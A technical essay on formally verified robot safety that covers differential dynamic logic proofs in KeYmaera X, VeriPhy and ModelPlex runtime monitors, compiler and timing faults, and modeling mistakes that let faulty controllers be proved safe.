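Memory isolation matters because the controller and the sandbox run on the same computer. A faulty controller that wrote past the end of an array could overwrite the stored value of V. If V changed from 25 to 2.5 cm/s, the threshold would fall from 5.5 to 0.55 cm. A robot already moving at 25 cm/s needs about 2.5 cm to stop, but the sandbox might not order it to stop until it was 0.55 cm from an obstacle.

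### Compilers, drivers and messages

Even a verified compiler can produce wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert's proof covers the translation from C to a list of processor instructions in memory. Unverified code then writes these instructions as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into machine code.

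CompCert has had several bugs in this last stage. One made it write the arguments in the wrong order for an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With 2, 3 and 4, such a mix-up could give 14 instead of 10. Few people noticed, because CompCert uses this instruction only when a programmer explicitly asks for it. Another bug, in the code that copies blocks of memory, made CompCert produce wrong machine code for four processor families without warning.

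CakeML avoids a separate assembler by generating machine code directly. Zaliva and colleagues' proof ends earlier, at LLVM IR, a language between source code and machine code that many compilers use. They leave the step from there to machine code to other projects.

Errors can also occur where code from different compilers meets, for example when a verified control program calls a driver. When a 32-bit number is passed in a 64-bit register, code from one compiler may leave arbitrary data in the upper 32 bits, while code from the other works correctly only if those bits are zero.

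The best evidence on where verified software fails comes from outside robotics. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16:

| Where | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
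| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One server crashed because its connecting code relied on a single operating system call to deliver a whole request, when a call may deliver only part of one. Another accepted duplicate network packets, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

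A robot with the duplicate-packet bug could replace a recent distance reading of 5 cm with an older one of 50 cm and drive on. Lost messages can also leave the program using an outdated distance. If the last reading to arrive is 1 m and the program keeps using it, a robot moving toward the obstacle at 25 cm/s hits it after 4 seconds.

These results support verification as much as they show its limits, since the verified protocols had no known bugs and such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. They also show that the connecting code is the place to test, and it was only a few hundred lines long, much shorter than a whole operating system.

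Thorough testing can still miss faults in a robot's software. *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues, 2021) examines an ABB paint robot that charges paint particles with up to 90,000 volts. An earlier version of its software sometimes failed to follow the voltage setting, and a certified test procedure that included trials of the whole robot with real paint had missed the fault. Murray and colleagues found such errors by checking a model of the software connected to a separate model of the electronics. The connection specifies which software output drives which physical input, and someone has to confirm that the real wiring matches it.

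### Late decisions

The corridor theorem requires a new decision within ε, but none of VeriPhy's proofs covers how long the code takes to run. The longest cycle Bohrer and colleagues measured on the GoPiGo3 was 0.22 seconds, but longer ones may be possible.

CakeML programs also pause now and then for garbage collection, which frees memory the program no longer needs. A long pause could delay a decision. The VeriPhy program runs a full garbage collection in every cycle so that each cycle takes about the same time. If a cycle still runs too long, the sandbox detects it afterwards.

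The age of the sensor reading matters too. Suppose the laser measures the distance at the beginning of a 0.22-second cycle and the motors receive the command at the end. The next command then takes effect 0.44 seconds after the measurement. In that time the robot can travel 11 cm, twice the threshold of 5.5 cm. So the developer has to set ε to 0.44 seconds, even though the program makes a decision every 0.22 seconds.

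#### A self-driving system

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) compares Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, with a dL model of the part that steers the car along a planned path. Ishii proved the model safe in KeYmaera X, then recorded simulated drives and checked whether the software behaved as the model allows.

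The model assumes a control cycle of at most 0.03 seconds, the longest that Ishii observed, but the software's settings allow up to 0.06. At 10 m/s, a car travels 30 cm in 0.03 seconds and 60 cm in 0.06. The controller was also supposed to keep acceleration within 1 m/s², and the model allowed up to 1.5 to cover most exceptions, but some recorded values reached 2.5.

Ishii divided the drives into short stretches, each ending at a target point. With tolerances of 20 cm and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the model's conditions in 83.9% of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77.3% in a more detailed one, and it reached its target in all of those stretches. The proof doesn't cover the remaining stretches, where the car broke at least one condition, although it reached its target in some of those too.

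#### Delays in ROS 2

Autoware is built on ROS 2, a widely used set of libraries that lets the parts of a robot's software exchange messages. The ROS 2 executor decides which waiting task runs next, so even a fast control program can make a decision late if it has to wait for other tasks.

*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes measurements of these delays. The time from input to output increased when the executor ran message-triggered tasks before timer-triggered ones. It also increased when the processor changed its clock speed or ran two threads on one core, because both delayed the timers. Switching on a power-saving mode could therefore invalidate even a careful measurement of ε.

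One of the studies in the survey measured the 95th percentile of the delay, the value that 95% of delays don't exceed. This is useful for comparing systems, but it isn't a safe value for ε, because a robot that makes 20 decisions a second would have a longer delay about once a second.

A safe value has to come from a worst-case analysis, which adds up the longest time each task can run and the longest it can wait. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) does this for executors that run several tasks in parallel, and changes the executor so that tasks in urgent chains always go first. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) gives priority to tasks that repeat more often. This lowered the calculated worst case for most chains of tasks, and for some by almost 90%. If the worst case for the corridor robot fell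 from 1 second to 0.1 seconds, the threshold would shrink from 25 cm to 2.5 cm.

These calculations still depend on the longest running time of each task. That time is hard to establish for the GoPiGo3's distance-sensor driver, which is written in Python.

### Can the prover be wrong?

KeYmaera X accepts the axioms of dL without proof. If one of them were false, KeYmaera X could prove a dangerous robot safe. Researchers have therefore checked the axioms with other provers, Isabelle and Coq. *KeYmaera X Verification*, a project page by Rose Bohrer, describes these proofs, which were published in 2017. They start from the definition of what a hybrid program does and show that the theory behind KeYmaera X is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true statements to a false one.

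KeYmaera X could implement a sound theory incorrectly, so Bohrer and colleagues also had it export its proofs. A separate checker, which they verified in Isabelle, rechecks every step. It can handle proofs with about 200,000 steps and took 6.5 seconds to check the proof for the corridor robot. A false theorem would have to pass both KeYmaera X and the checker to be accepted.

In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) defined hybrid programs inside PVS, a general-purpose prover, and proved each rule of dL as a lemma. Users can therefore carry out dL proofs in PVS without assuming any of dL's axioms. PVS also has a large library of mathematics, including sines and cosines, and can prove statements about a whole class of hybrid programs at once, such as programs with any number of vehicles.

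Both approaches shift trust to another prover, and provers have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They consider it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger such a bug and then miss the resulting error in testing.

The arithmetic solvers are a more practical concern. The theorem about VeriPhy's proof checker assumes that every statement about real arithmetic in the proof is true, and the checker doesn't test these statements itself. Some solvers can produce a proof of their answers, but Bohrer and colleagues didn't use them because they are too slow for large problems. A person can check the arithmetic by hand for the corridor robot, but not for the much larger aircraft proofs.

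## Can the robot check the proof's assumptions while it runs?

Some of a proof's assumptions are about things the robot can measure. It can time its own control cycles, compare each command with the model's limits, and check how much room it has left. A runtime monitor is a program that makes these checks while the robot runs. If a check fails, the robot switches to a fallback, usually braking.

VeriPhy's sandbox works this way, as did the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. In Simplex, a trusted check either passes on an untrusted controller's command or replaces it with one from a trusted fallback. Safety then depends on the check and the fallback, so developers can change the controller without a new proof. The check and the fallback can be much simpler than the controller, which can even be a neural network. Prebet and colleagues used the method described below for their highway networks.

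### Deriving the check from the proof

The robot has to check each command before it takes effect. Checking only the safety property, which for the corridor robot is d ≥ 0, comes too late. A robot that is 1 cm from the obstacle and moving at 25 cm/s passes this check and hits the obstacle 0.04 seconds later. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) points out that checking the invariant also comes too late, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback works.

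ModelPlex, a feature of KeYmaera X, derives the right check from the verified model. It uses a second kind of dL formula, ⟨α⟩P, which means that P holds after at least one run of α. Let v⁺, d⁺ and t⁺ be the values after the untrusted controller has made its decision. For the corridor robot, the command complies with the model if

⟨ctrl⟩(v = v⁺ ∧ d = d⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)

In words, the model's control program could have produced these values, and the clock is still within the limit for the next cycle.

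A robot can't evaluate this formula directly, because ctrl contains arbitrary choices and the robot would have to search through them. KeYmaera X therefore removes the program from the formula in advance:

1. The choice between "drive" and "stop" becomes "or", because one suitable run is enough.
2. The test ?d ≥ εV becomes the condition d ≥ εV.
3. The arbitrary speed becomes "some v between 0 and V equals v⁺", which is the same as 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
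4. The assignment t := 0 turns t = t⁺ into t⁺ = 0, and t ≤ ε into 0 ≤ ε.

What remains is the controller monitor that Bohrer and colleagues give for this model, here with its conditions in a different order:

(v⁺ = 0 ∨ (0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V ∧ d ≥ εV)) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v⁺ = 0 | The command is to stop, which needs no room |
| ∨ (0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V ∧ d ≥ εV) | Or the new speed is within the limits, and there is room for a full cycle at top speed |
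| t⁺ = 0 | The controller has restarted the clock |
| d⁺ = d | The controller has not changed the stored distance |
| V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 | The constants have sensible values |

KeYmaera X can't prove this formula, because it is false for some values. Instead, the robot evaluates it with the actual numbers in every cycle, which takes eight comparisons and one multiplication. With a threshold of 5.5 cm, a command to drive at 1 cm/s fails the check when the obstacle is 5 cm away, and a command to drive at 30 cm/s fails it at any distance.

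If the command passes the check and the invariant holds, the safety theorem applies to the command, however the controller chose it. If the command fails, the robot discards it and stops, which is safe in the model because the command never reaches the motors.

### Comparing the motion with the model

The controller monitor can't detect that a cycle took too long or that the obstacle is approaching. A second check, the plant monitor, tests whether the latest measurements fit the model's description of the motion.

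For the corridor robot, the exact prediction is d⁺ = d − vt⁺, and a measurement error of a millimetre would violate it. Exact monitors can also raise alarms when measurements are perfect and nothing is wrong. For example, Platzer describes monitors for the bouncing-ball model that require the ball to leave the ground as fast as it arrived. A real ball that lands at 5 m/s and leaves at 4 m/s fails this check, although it stays below its starting height.

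Bohrer and colleagues therefore check only what the safety proof uses. The proof relied on the condition d ≥ v(ε − t), so the plant monitor is

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The first part fails if the cycle took longer than ε, and the second fails if the robot has less room than it needs for the rest of the cycle. A robot moving at 25 cm/s must have at least 1 cm left if the reading is taken 0.18 seconds after the decision.

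The plant monitor is a loose test because it ignores the previous distance. If an obstacle jumps from 20 cm away to 2 cm away within one cycle, the plant monitor passes, and the controller monitor then allows only a command to stop. More seriously, the plant monitor accepts any reading that overstates the distance. If the sensor reports 150 cm when the obstacle is 5 cm away, both monitors pass and the robot drives on. Comparing each reading with the previous one would reveal such a jump, but ordinary sensor noise would then cause more alarms.

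### The trial on the GoPiGo3

Bohrer and colleagues tested both monitors on the GoPiGo3 using the machine code that VeriPhy generated. The robot's laser sensor covers an angle of 25° and typically measures up to 2 m indoors against a white background. It detects obstacles about 94% of the time.

The robot started at rest, 75 cm from an obstacle, and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Bohrer and colleagues tried two untrusted controllers:

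- The correct controller kept to the chosen speed while that was safe and then stopped. It never violated the controller monitor.
- The faulty controller also began at the chosen speed but switched to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, and the fallback stopped the robot.

The fallback took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The takeover distance is plausible because at full speed the robot travels about 5 cm between decisions and has to stop at the first decision where it is less than 5.5 cm from the obstacle.

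When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. The theorem doesn't cover the approaching obstacle, because the model assumes that obstacles stay still.

In additional simulations, small sensor disturbances did not violate the plant monitor, but large ones and an obstacle that behaved maliciously did, and the robot switched to the fallback. The paper's text says that the fallback ensured safety in simulation, but a figure caption says that the environment caused a collision in the runs with plant violations. Both could be true if the obstacle ran into a robot that had already stopped.

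The trial shows that the monitors can run on cheap hardware and stop a faulty controller without stopping a correct one too early. It gives little evidence of how often the monitors would fail, because the results for the real robot are four curves, one for each situation.

The sensor's 94% detection rate is a reason for caution. If misses are independent and each produces a long reading, the sensor would miss the obstacle in about 6 of every 100 approaches at the decision where the robot first has to stop. The robot could then drive up to 5.5 cm farther, and neither monitor would detect the mistake, because both use the same reading as the controller. A second sensor that works differently, such as a bumper switch, could catch some of these cases.

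### A simulated car at higher speeds

The GoPiGo3 drives in a straight line and sets its speed directly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies the same method to a car that accelerates and steers. The car follows arcs and straight lines between waypoints and has to meet a speed limit at each waypoint. The proof doesn't mention obstacles, so avoiding them depends on a planner choosing waypoints and speed limits that keep the car clear.

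No car follows an arc exactly, so the model widens each arc into a band, with a tolerance of 1 m in the tests. The controller monitor checks that the waypoint lies within the band for the chosen curve and that the car still has enough distance to reach a permitted speed. The plant monitor checks that these conditions still hold as the car moves. If a check fails, the car brakes as hard as it can.

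The tests took place in AirSim, a simulator with more detailed physics than the model. Three differently tuned proportional-derivative (PD) controllers steered more strongly the farther the car was from its intended position and direction. A cruder "bang-bang" controller switched between hard left and hard right. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline.

| Track | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
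|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium turns | PD, three tunings | 6.3–12.6 m/s | 0.1–0.2% | 8.2–14% |
| | Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | PD, three tunings | 4.0–4.7 m/s | 1.0–4.7% | 4.0–11% |
| | Bang-bang | 3.8 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Clover, wide fast curves | PD, three tunings | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
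| | Bang-bang | Did not finish | – | – |
| | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations on any track. They conclude that the model's assumptions "hold in practice", but that meeting them trades off against driving fast.

That conclusion is reasonable for the two slower tracks, where the PD controllers passed 86 to 96% of the plant checks, but not for the clover track. Bohrer and colleagues write that a successful simulation should comply with the monitors "a large majority of the time", and on the clover track the car complied with the plant monitor about a third of the time. All three tunings gave the same result there, and human drivers failed almost half of the checks, so better tuning alone would probably not have fixed this. At 29.5 m/s (106 km/h), the car also covers the 1 m tolerance in 0.03 seconds.

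Even at the lowest failure rate, 4%, the plant monitor's check would fail every two and a half seconds on average if it ran ten times a second. The theorem would then cover only the parts of the drive between failures.

The absence of safety violations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorem requires the car to be within the speed limits only when it is within 1 m of the waypoint. A car that passes 3 m to one side doesn't violate it. It is unclear whether the fallback kept the car safe on the clover track. The car averaged 29.5 m/s, almost the same speed as the human drivers, which it could hardly have done if it had braked at full force after two thirds of its checks. The braking must have been brief or had little effect.

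A developer can still learn from the 66% that this model is unsuitable for fast driving. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model if its monitor often detects behavior that doesn't fit it. A developer could also widen the tolerance, but a car allowed to stray 3 m from its path can end up in the next lane.

### How tight should the monitor be?

A more recent experiment shows how the tolerance affects the number of alarms. Ishii adapted the 2019 waypoint model for Autoware and wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach. Ishii tried many tolerances besides the 20 cm and 0.8 m/s described earlier. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the simple simulator and the second is for the more detailed one.

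| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Met all conditions | Broke a condition but reached the target | Broke a condition and missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.8 m/s | 83.9% / 77.3% | 1.1% / 1.2% | 5.7% / 10.3% |
| 5 cm | 0.8 m/s | 63.9% / 43.7% | 6.6% / 3.8% | 20.1% / 39.8% |
| 80 cm | 0.8 m/s | 84.9% / 80.7% | 1.8% / 2.3% | 3.8% / 5.6% |
| 20 cm | 0.2 m/s | 70.4% / 66.5% | 3.0% / 2.8% | 17.2% / 19.5% |
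| 20 cm | 3.2 m/s | 84.6% / 77.7% | 4.5% / 6.4% | 1.5% / 4.8% |

The remaining stretches, about a tenth of the total, didn't satisfy the initial condition.

An alarm can be considered false if the car reaches its target anyway. A position tolerance of 5 cm led to many more alarms, but most were correct because the car missed such a small target. Raising the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s made most of the alarms false, because the car now counted as reaching most of the targets it had missed before but still broke other conditions on the way. A looser tolerance therefore doesn't necessarily make the alarms more reliable.

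In all the settings Ishii tried, no stretch that met every condition missed its target, as the proof predicts. This suggests that Ishii transferred the conditions to Autoware correctly. But Ishii ran the monitor on recordings, so the monitor never had to stop a car. The check is fast enough to run during a drive, but Ishii leaves it to future work to use the check to enforce safety.

Monitors can also be built without a proof. RTAMT is a software library for monitoring robots against requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measurements change over time. According to *RTAMT* (2025), people use runtime assurance when they can't verify a system in advance. An RTAMT monitor can calculate how close the robot is to violating a requirement. If a robot has to stay at least 30 cm from people and measures 42 cm, the margin is 12 cm. Whether it can stop within those 12 cm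 depends on its speed, brakes and cycle time. A monitor derived from a dL proof includes these quantities because the model does.

### What the fallback can still do

The monitor can catch a controller violation before the robot acts on it, but it can detect a plant violation only after it has happened. The robot in the stopping-distance example starts to brake at 1.05 m/s with 55 cm to go. If its brakes have only half their normal strength, a plant monitor with a perfect speed sensor can detect the problem after one 0.05-second cycle, because the speed has fallen by 0.025 m/s instead of 0.05 m/s. But the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at 0.74 m/s, just as it would have without a monitor.

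Mitsch and Platzer proved in 2018 that a robot can recover from a plant violation if the fallback begins where the violation begins and the motion then follows the model. A real robot can't go back to that moment, so Bohrer and colleagues call the fallback a best effort. In VeriPhy, the verified loop ends after a plant violation, and unverified code takes over.

The robot can stop safely after an alarm only if it already has room to spare when the alarm goes off. ModelPlex therefore has a third check, the prediction monitor, which tests whether the next state would be safe even if the motion deviated from the model by up to a given amount. If the corridor robot can roll up to 8% faster than commanded, it may drive at full speed only with at least 5.94 cm of room instead of 5.5 cm. A deviation of up to 8% may then trigger an alarm, but the robot still has room to stop.

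#### When braking is dangerous

The fallback must also be safe. Stopping the motors is usually safe for a wheeled robot, but a drone that switches them off 5 m above the ground hits it a second later at almost 10 m/s. The drone could hover instead, but that requires working motors, a charged battery and room to slow down. A drone flying at 10 m/s needs about 17 m to stop if it decelerates at 3 m/s².

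In Mitsch and Platzer's aircraft example, the fallback is circling instead of braking. Two aircraft fly at constant speed, and the pilot of one can either fly straight or circle. Circling takes up space, so in the model the pilot may circle only when the other aircraft will not cross the circle. The pilot has to start circling while that condition is still true, whereas the corridor robot may stop at any time.

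A load can make an ordinary stop dangerous. Suppose a gripper can support up to 25 newtons before an object slips. It can carry a 2 kg object, which weighs about 20 newtons, but if the arm is moving downwards and decelerates at more than 2.7 m/s², the object slips out. A fallback that always brakes at full strength would drop it, and a model that omits the object can't represent this. A gentler fallback avoids the problem but needs a longer stopping distance, which the developer has to include in the proof.

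### Monitoring with uncertain sensors

The monitors described so far treat each reading as the true value. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 extension allows each reading to be off by up to Δ. Its monitor accepts consecutive readings if the model allows a transition between some possible true values, each within Δ of its reading.

The monitor can accept the readings if it finds just one set of possible true values that fits them. The real values could be different, but the proof already requires every decision to be safe for all the true values compatible with a reading.

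A monitor that compares only two successive readings can miss a deviation that builds up slowly. Suppose the robot with half-strength brakes measures its speed with an error of up to 0.1 m/s. Measurement error alone can make the change between two readings differ from the predicted change by up to 0.2 m/s, so the monitor must tolerate differences that large to avoid false alarms. The weak brakes cause a discrepancy of only 0.025 m/s per cycle, so the monitor never raises an alarm if the measurement error stays about the same from one reading to the next.

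Mitsch and Platzer's solution is for the monitor to update, after each reading, the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. Suppose the readings in the example happen to be exact, although the monitor must still allow for an error of 0.1 m/s. After nine cycles, or 0.45 seconds, the accumulated discrepancy is 0.225 m/s, no true speed fits all the readings, and the monitor raises the alarm. It has detected the weak brakes, but the robot has already covered about 42 of its 55 cm, and it is too late to prevent this collision. The robot could have found the fault in time by testing its brakes earlier, with more room ahead.

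Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. For a water tank with an uncertain level sensor, 94% of the steps that the monitor accepted fit the model, and the other 6% contained a disturbance that the sensor's uncertainty had hidden. The monitor also rejected 7% of the steps that did fit the model, which is about three false alarms per 50-step run.

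Uncertainty also makes the formulas longer. For the ground robot's collision-avoidance model, the monitor has 275 arithmetic and logical operators when only the actuators are uncertain, and 10,980 when the sensors are, partly because the automatic simplification ran out of time. A computer can still evaluate the longer formula quickly, but a person can't read it clause by clause, as they can the corridor monitor, and has to rely on the proof that it is correct.

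All of this assumes that no reading is ever off by more than Δ. If a sensor suddenly fails, its new readings may contradict its earlier ones, and the monitor can detect that. But if a camera's neural network never detects a person sitting on the floor, its readings are consistent with an empty corridor, and the monitor accepts them until the robot reaches the person.

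## Does the proved property match what people mean by safe?

If the assumptions about motion, sensing and software all hold, the proof guarantees its postcondition, a formula that someone chose. Most people would ask for a guarantee that the robot never collides with anything, but no proof can establish this when others can run into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore aim for the weaker property that the robot is never to blame for a collision, which requires a rule for deciding who is to blame.

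### Four meanings of "safe"

Mitsch and colleagues proved four versions, each with its own rule. In the table, v is the robot's speed, V is the obstacles' maximum speed, τ (tau) is their maximum reaction time, and bₒ is their minimum braking deceleration.

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Its distance from every obstacle is always above 0 | They never move |
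| Passive safety | While v ≠ 0, the distance is above 0 | They move at V or less |
| Passive friendly safety | While v ≠ 0, the distance is above V²/(2bₒ) + τV | They move at V or less, react within τ and can brake at bₒ |
| Passive orientation safety | While v ≠ 0, the distance is above 0 for obstacles it could see when it chose its curve, and it stays inside the area it could see | They move at V or less, and those out of sight keep clear of the robot |

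A robot can satisfy static safety by driving at full speed towards a person standing still and stopping a centimetre short. If the person steps forward, the theorem no longer applies.

A good argument for passive safety is that if every robot, vehicle and person followed it, nobody would collide, since at least one party to any collision is moving. But others may be unable to stop in time. Suppose a robot comes out from behind a shelf and stops in an aisle, 4 m in front of a forklift moving at 3 m/s. The driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so the forklift needs 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 m to stop. It hits the robot at about 2.2 m/s, yet the robot satisfied passive safety because it was standing still. In an earlier version of their article, Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as free to "go kamikaze".

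Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave those 5.25 m. To prove that the obstacle can stop in that distance, Mitsch and colleagues replaced their usual obstacle, which can stop instantly, with one that has to brake to a stop. They also kept the obstacle on a straight line, because a robot at an intersection should not force cars to change lanes. If the driver doesn't brake, the collision counts as the driver's fault. A robot still satisfies the property if it repeatedly stops 5.3 m in front of forklifts moving at 3 m/s, so that their drivers have to brake almost as hard as they can.

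Passive orientation safety suits roads with lanes. Under passive safety, a robot may have to stop because something is close behind it, even if driving on would increase the distance. Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. But two robots driving side by side, each with a narrow view to the front, can collide when their paths cross without either violating the property. Mitsch and colleagues note that this can't happen if every robot can see the full 180° ahead, or if lane markings keep the paths apart.

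### What the obstacles' speed costs

The robot in the stopping-distance example needs 0.6025 m to stop for a stationary obstacle when it is moving at 1 m/s (with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s). It stops within ε + (v + Aε)/b = 1.10 seconds. An obstacle moving at speed V can come V × 1.10 s closer in that time. Adding this to the static distance gives the condition for passive safety:

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

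For V = 1 m/s, this distance is 0.5 + 1 + 0.2025 = 1.7025 m, almost three times the static distance. The last column of the table adds the room that passive friendly safety requires for the forklift driver.

| Obstacles' maximum speed | Passive safety | Passive friendly safety (τ = 1 s, bₒ = 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.95 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.80 m | 5.80 m |
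| 3 m/s | 3.90 m | 9.15 m |

A robot that can't tell forklifts from shelves would have to keep 9.15 m away from the shelves too, which few warehouses have room for. A developer may therefore be tempted to choose a low V. If V is 1 m/s and someone runs towards the robot at 3 m/s from 1.70 m away, the robot starts braking at its next decision but is still moving at 0.66 m/s when they collide, about 0.44 seconds after the person was 1.70 m away.

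Passive safety requires very few assumptions about obstacles beyond the speed limit. In the basic model, obstacles can change direction only when the robot makes a decision. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which obstacles can turn any number of times between two decisions, and the required distance is the same.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Even a well-chosen postcondition is worth little if a mistake in the model makes the theorem true. Suppose the corridor robot's initial condition says that it starts at least 200 cm from the obstacle, because that is how people will set it up, and at most 150 cm away, because that is the range of its sensor. No distance satisfies both requirements. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so KeYmaera X would prove this robot safe even if it had no brakes.

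A condition in the wrong place can have the same effect. Suppose the developer writes the plant as

{d' = −v, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ d ≥ 0}

In the model, time can pass only while the distance to the obstacle, d, is at least zero, so no run reaches a negative distance. The theorem therefore holds even if the control program only sets the speed to its maximum (v := V). In that case, the robot drives into the obstacle at top speed, and the model stops at the moment of impact.

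KeYmaera X's user guide, *Avoiding Common Modeling Mistakes*, warns against this and recommends putting only facts about the physical world after the &. That advice doesn't settle every case. The guide's example of an acceptable fact is that a falling ball never goes through the ground. A robot can't go through a solid wall either, but people want to prevent the robot from hitting the wall, while they don't mind the ball hitting the ground.

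The guide also describes a test that excludes most of the motion from the proof. An object starts at x = 0 and moves at 5 m/s for up to 10 seconds, followed by the test ?(t = 10). The test discards all runs that end earlier, so the prover confirms that x = 50 after every remaining run. If ?(v = 0) came after the corridor robot's plant, the theorem would cover only the moments when the robot is standing still.

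#### An obstacle that gets out of the way

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a mistake that is harder to spot. It models a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. In every cycle, the model may put the obstacle anywhere that still leaves the car room to brake. This seems fair, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.

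The controller is faulty because it checks only that the car can't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle, a cycle lasts 1 second, and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². The car can cover at most 1 m in that cycle, so the check passes. The car then accelerates at 1.8 m/s², and a second later it is 10 cm from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. At the model's normal braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 54 cm to stop. Stopping within 10 cm would require braking at more than 16 m/s².

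A real car would crash, but in the model a new cycle begins with the assumption that the obstacle is at least 54 cm ahead. The obstacle therefore has to jump at least 44 cm down the road, and KeYmaera X proves the controller safe.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by also requiring the model to allow the obstacle to stay where it is whenever the invariant holds. The proof used the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle, which is still true at 10 cm and 1.8 m/s, so the model fails the requirement there. A stronger invariant, that the car always has room to brake, meets the requirement, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof fails. Selvaraj and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the requirement rules out this kind of mistake for all models with the same structure.

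In their other example, a safety controller can override the commands of an ordinary driving program. The model assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther in one cycle than its braking distance. The safety controller therefore never has to prevent a crash, and the proof doesn't establish whether it could. As printed, the assumption is so strict that it keeps the car safe by preventing it from moving at all. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so it may not accelerate.

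### Finding out why a proof succeeded

A developer can check for such mistakes in several ways. The simplest is to use a solver to look for a starting state that satisfies the initial condition. If there is none, the theorem is true only because it applies to no starting state.

Another way is to prove liveness, which means that the robot can achieve something useful. Bohrer and colleagues point out that a motionless robot is "technically safe", so they also proved a liveness property for their model of a waypoint-following car. At any point in the drive, if the car is still moving and hasn't passed its waypoint, some permitted choice of accelerations takes it there within the speed limits. This proof took 225,607 automatic steps, compared with 53,883 for safety.

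Liveness proofs need their own assumptions about how other agents behave. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can cross an intersection, but only if the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, because otherwise that vehicle could park in the intersection forever. A robot that has to stop at a waypoint needs a target area large enough for its approach speed. At 0.5 m/s, the example robot needs an area more than 15 cm long. These theorems show only that the robot can reach its goal if it makes the right choices, and a control program that always chooses to brake also complies with the model.

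The developer can also break the controller on purpose, for example by deleting the test d ≥ εV, and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, safety doesn't depend on the controller.

| Mistake | Look for a valid starting state | Prove liveness | Break the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory initial condition | Exposes it | Misses it, because the liveness theorem is empty too | Exposes it |
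| d ≥ 0 in the plant | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Car that can never move off | Misses it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the broken safety controller never overrides a command |
| Obstacle that jumps away | Misses it | Misses it | Can miss it, because a worse controller may fail the proof |

Breaking a model in many ways is slow because every change needs a new proof. In *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) instead label every condition in the model and record which ones a single proof uses. For the corridor robot with d ≥ 0 in the plant, this record would show that the proof never uses the controller's test.

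Dotzel and colleagues give the example of a skydiver who may keep the parachute closed only above 100 m and only if the fall will stay slow enough for the next cycle. The proof doesn't need the height test, so the model is stricter than necessary. They write that the speed test could also be removed, but this can't be right for the model they print. Without that test, the skydiver could fall all the way to the ground with a closed parachute, and the theorem about the landing speed would be false. A developer should therefore repeat the proof after removing any condition from a model.

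### Harms that the formula leaves out

All four safety properties are about distance. A robot can keep its distance and still do harm:

- It brakes for a person, and the crate it is carrying slides off and lands on the person's foot.
- It stops in front of an emergency exit. By the passive-safety formula, the example robot may not start moving while anyone who could walk at 1 m/s is within about 10 cm, so people squeezing past would keep it there.
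- It gives a patient someone else's medicine.

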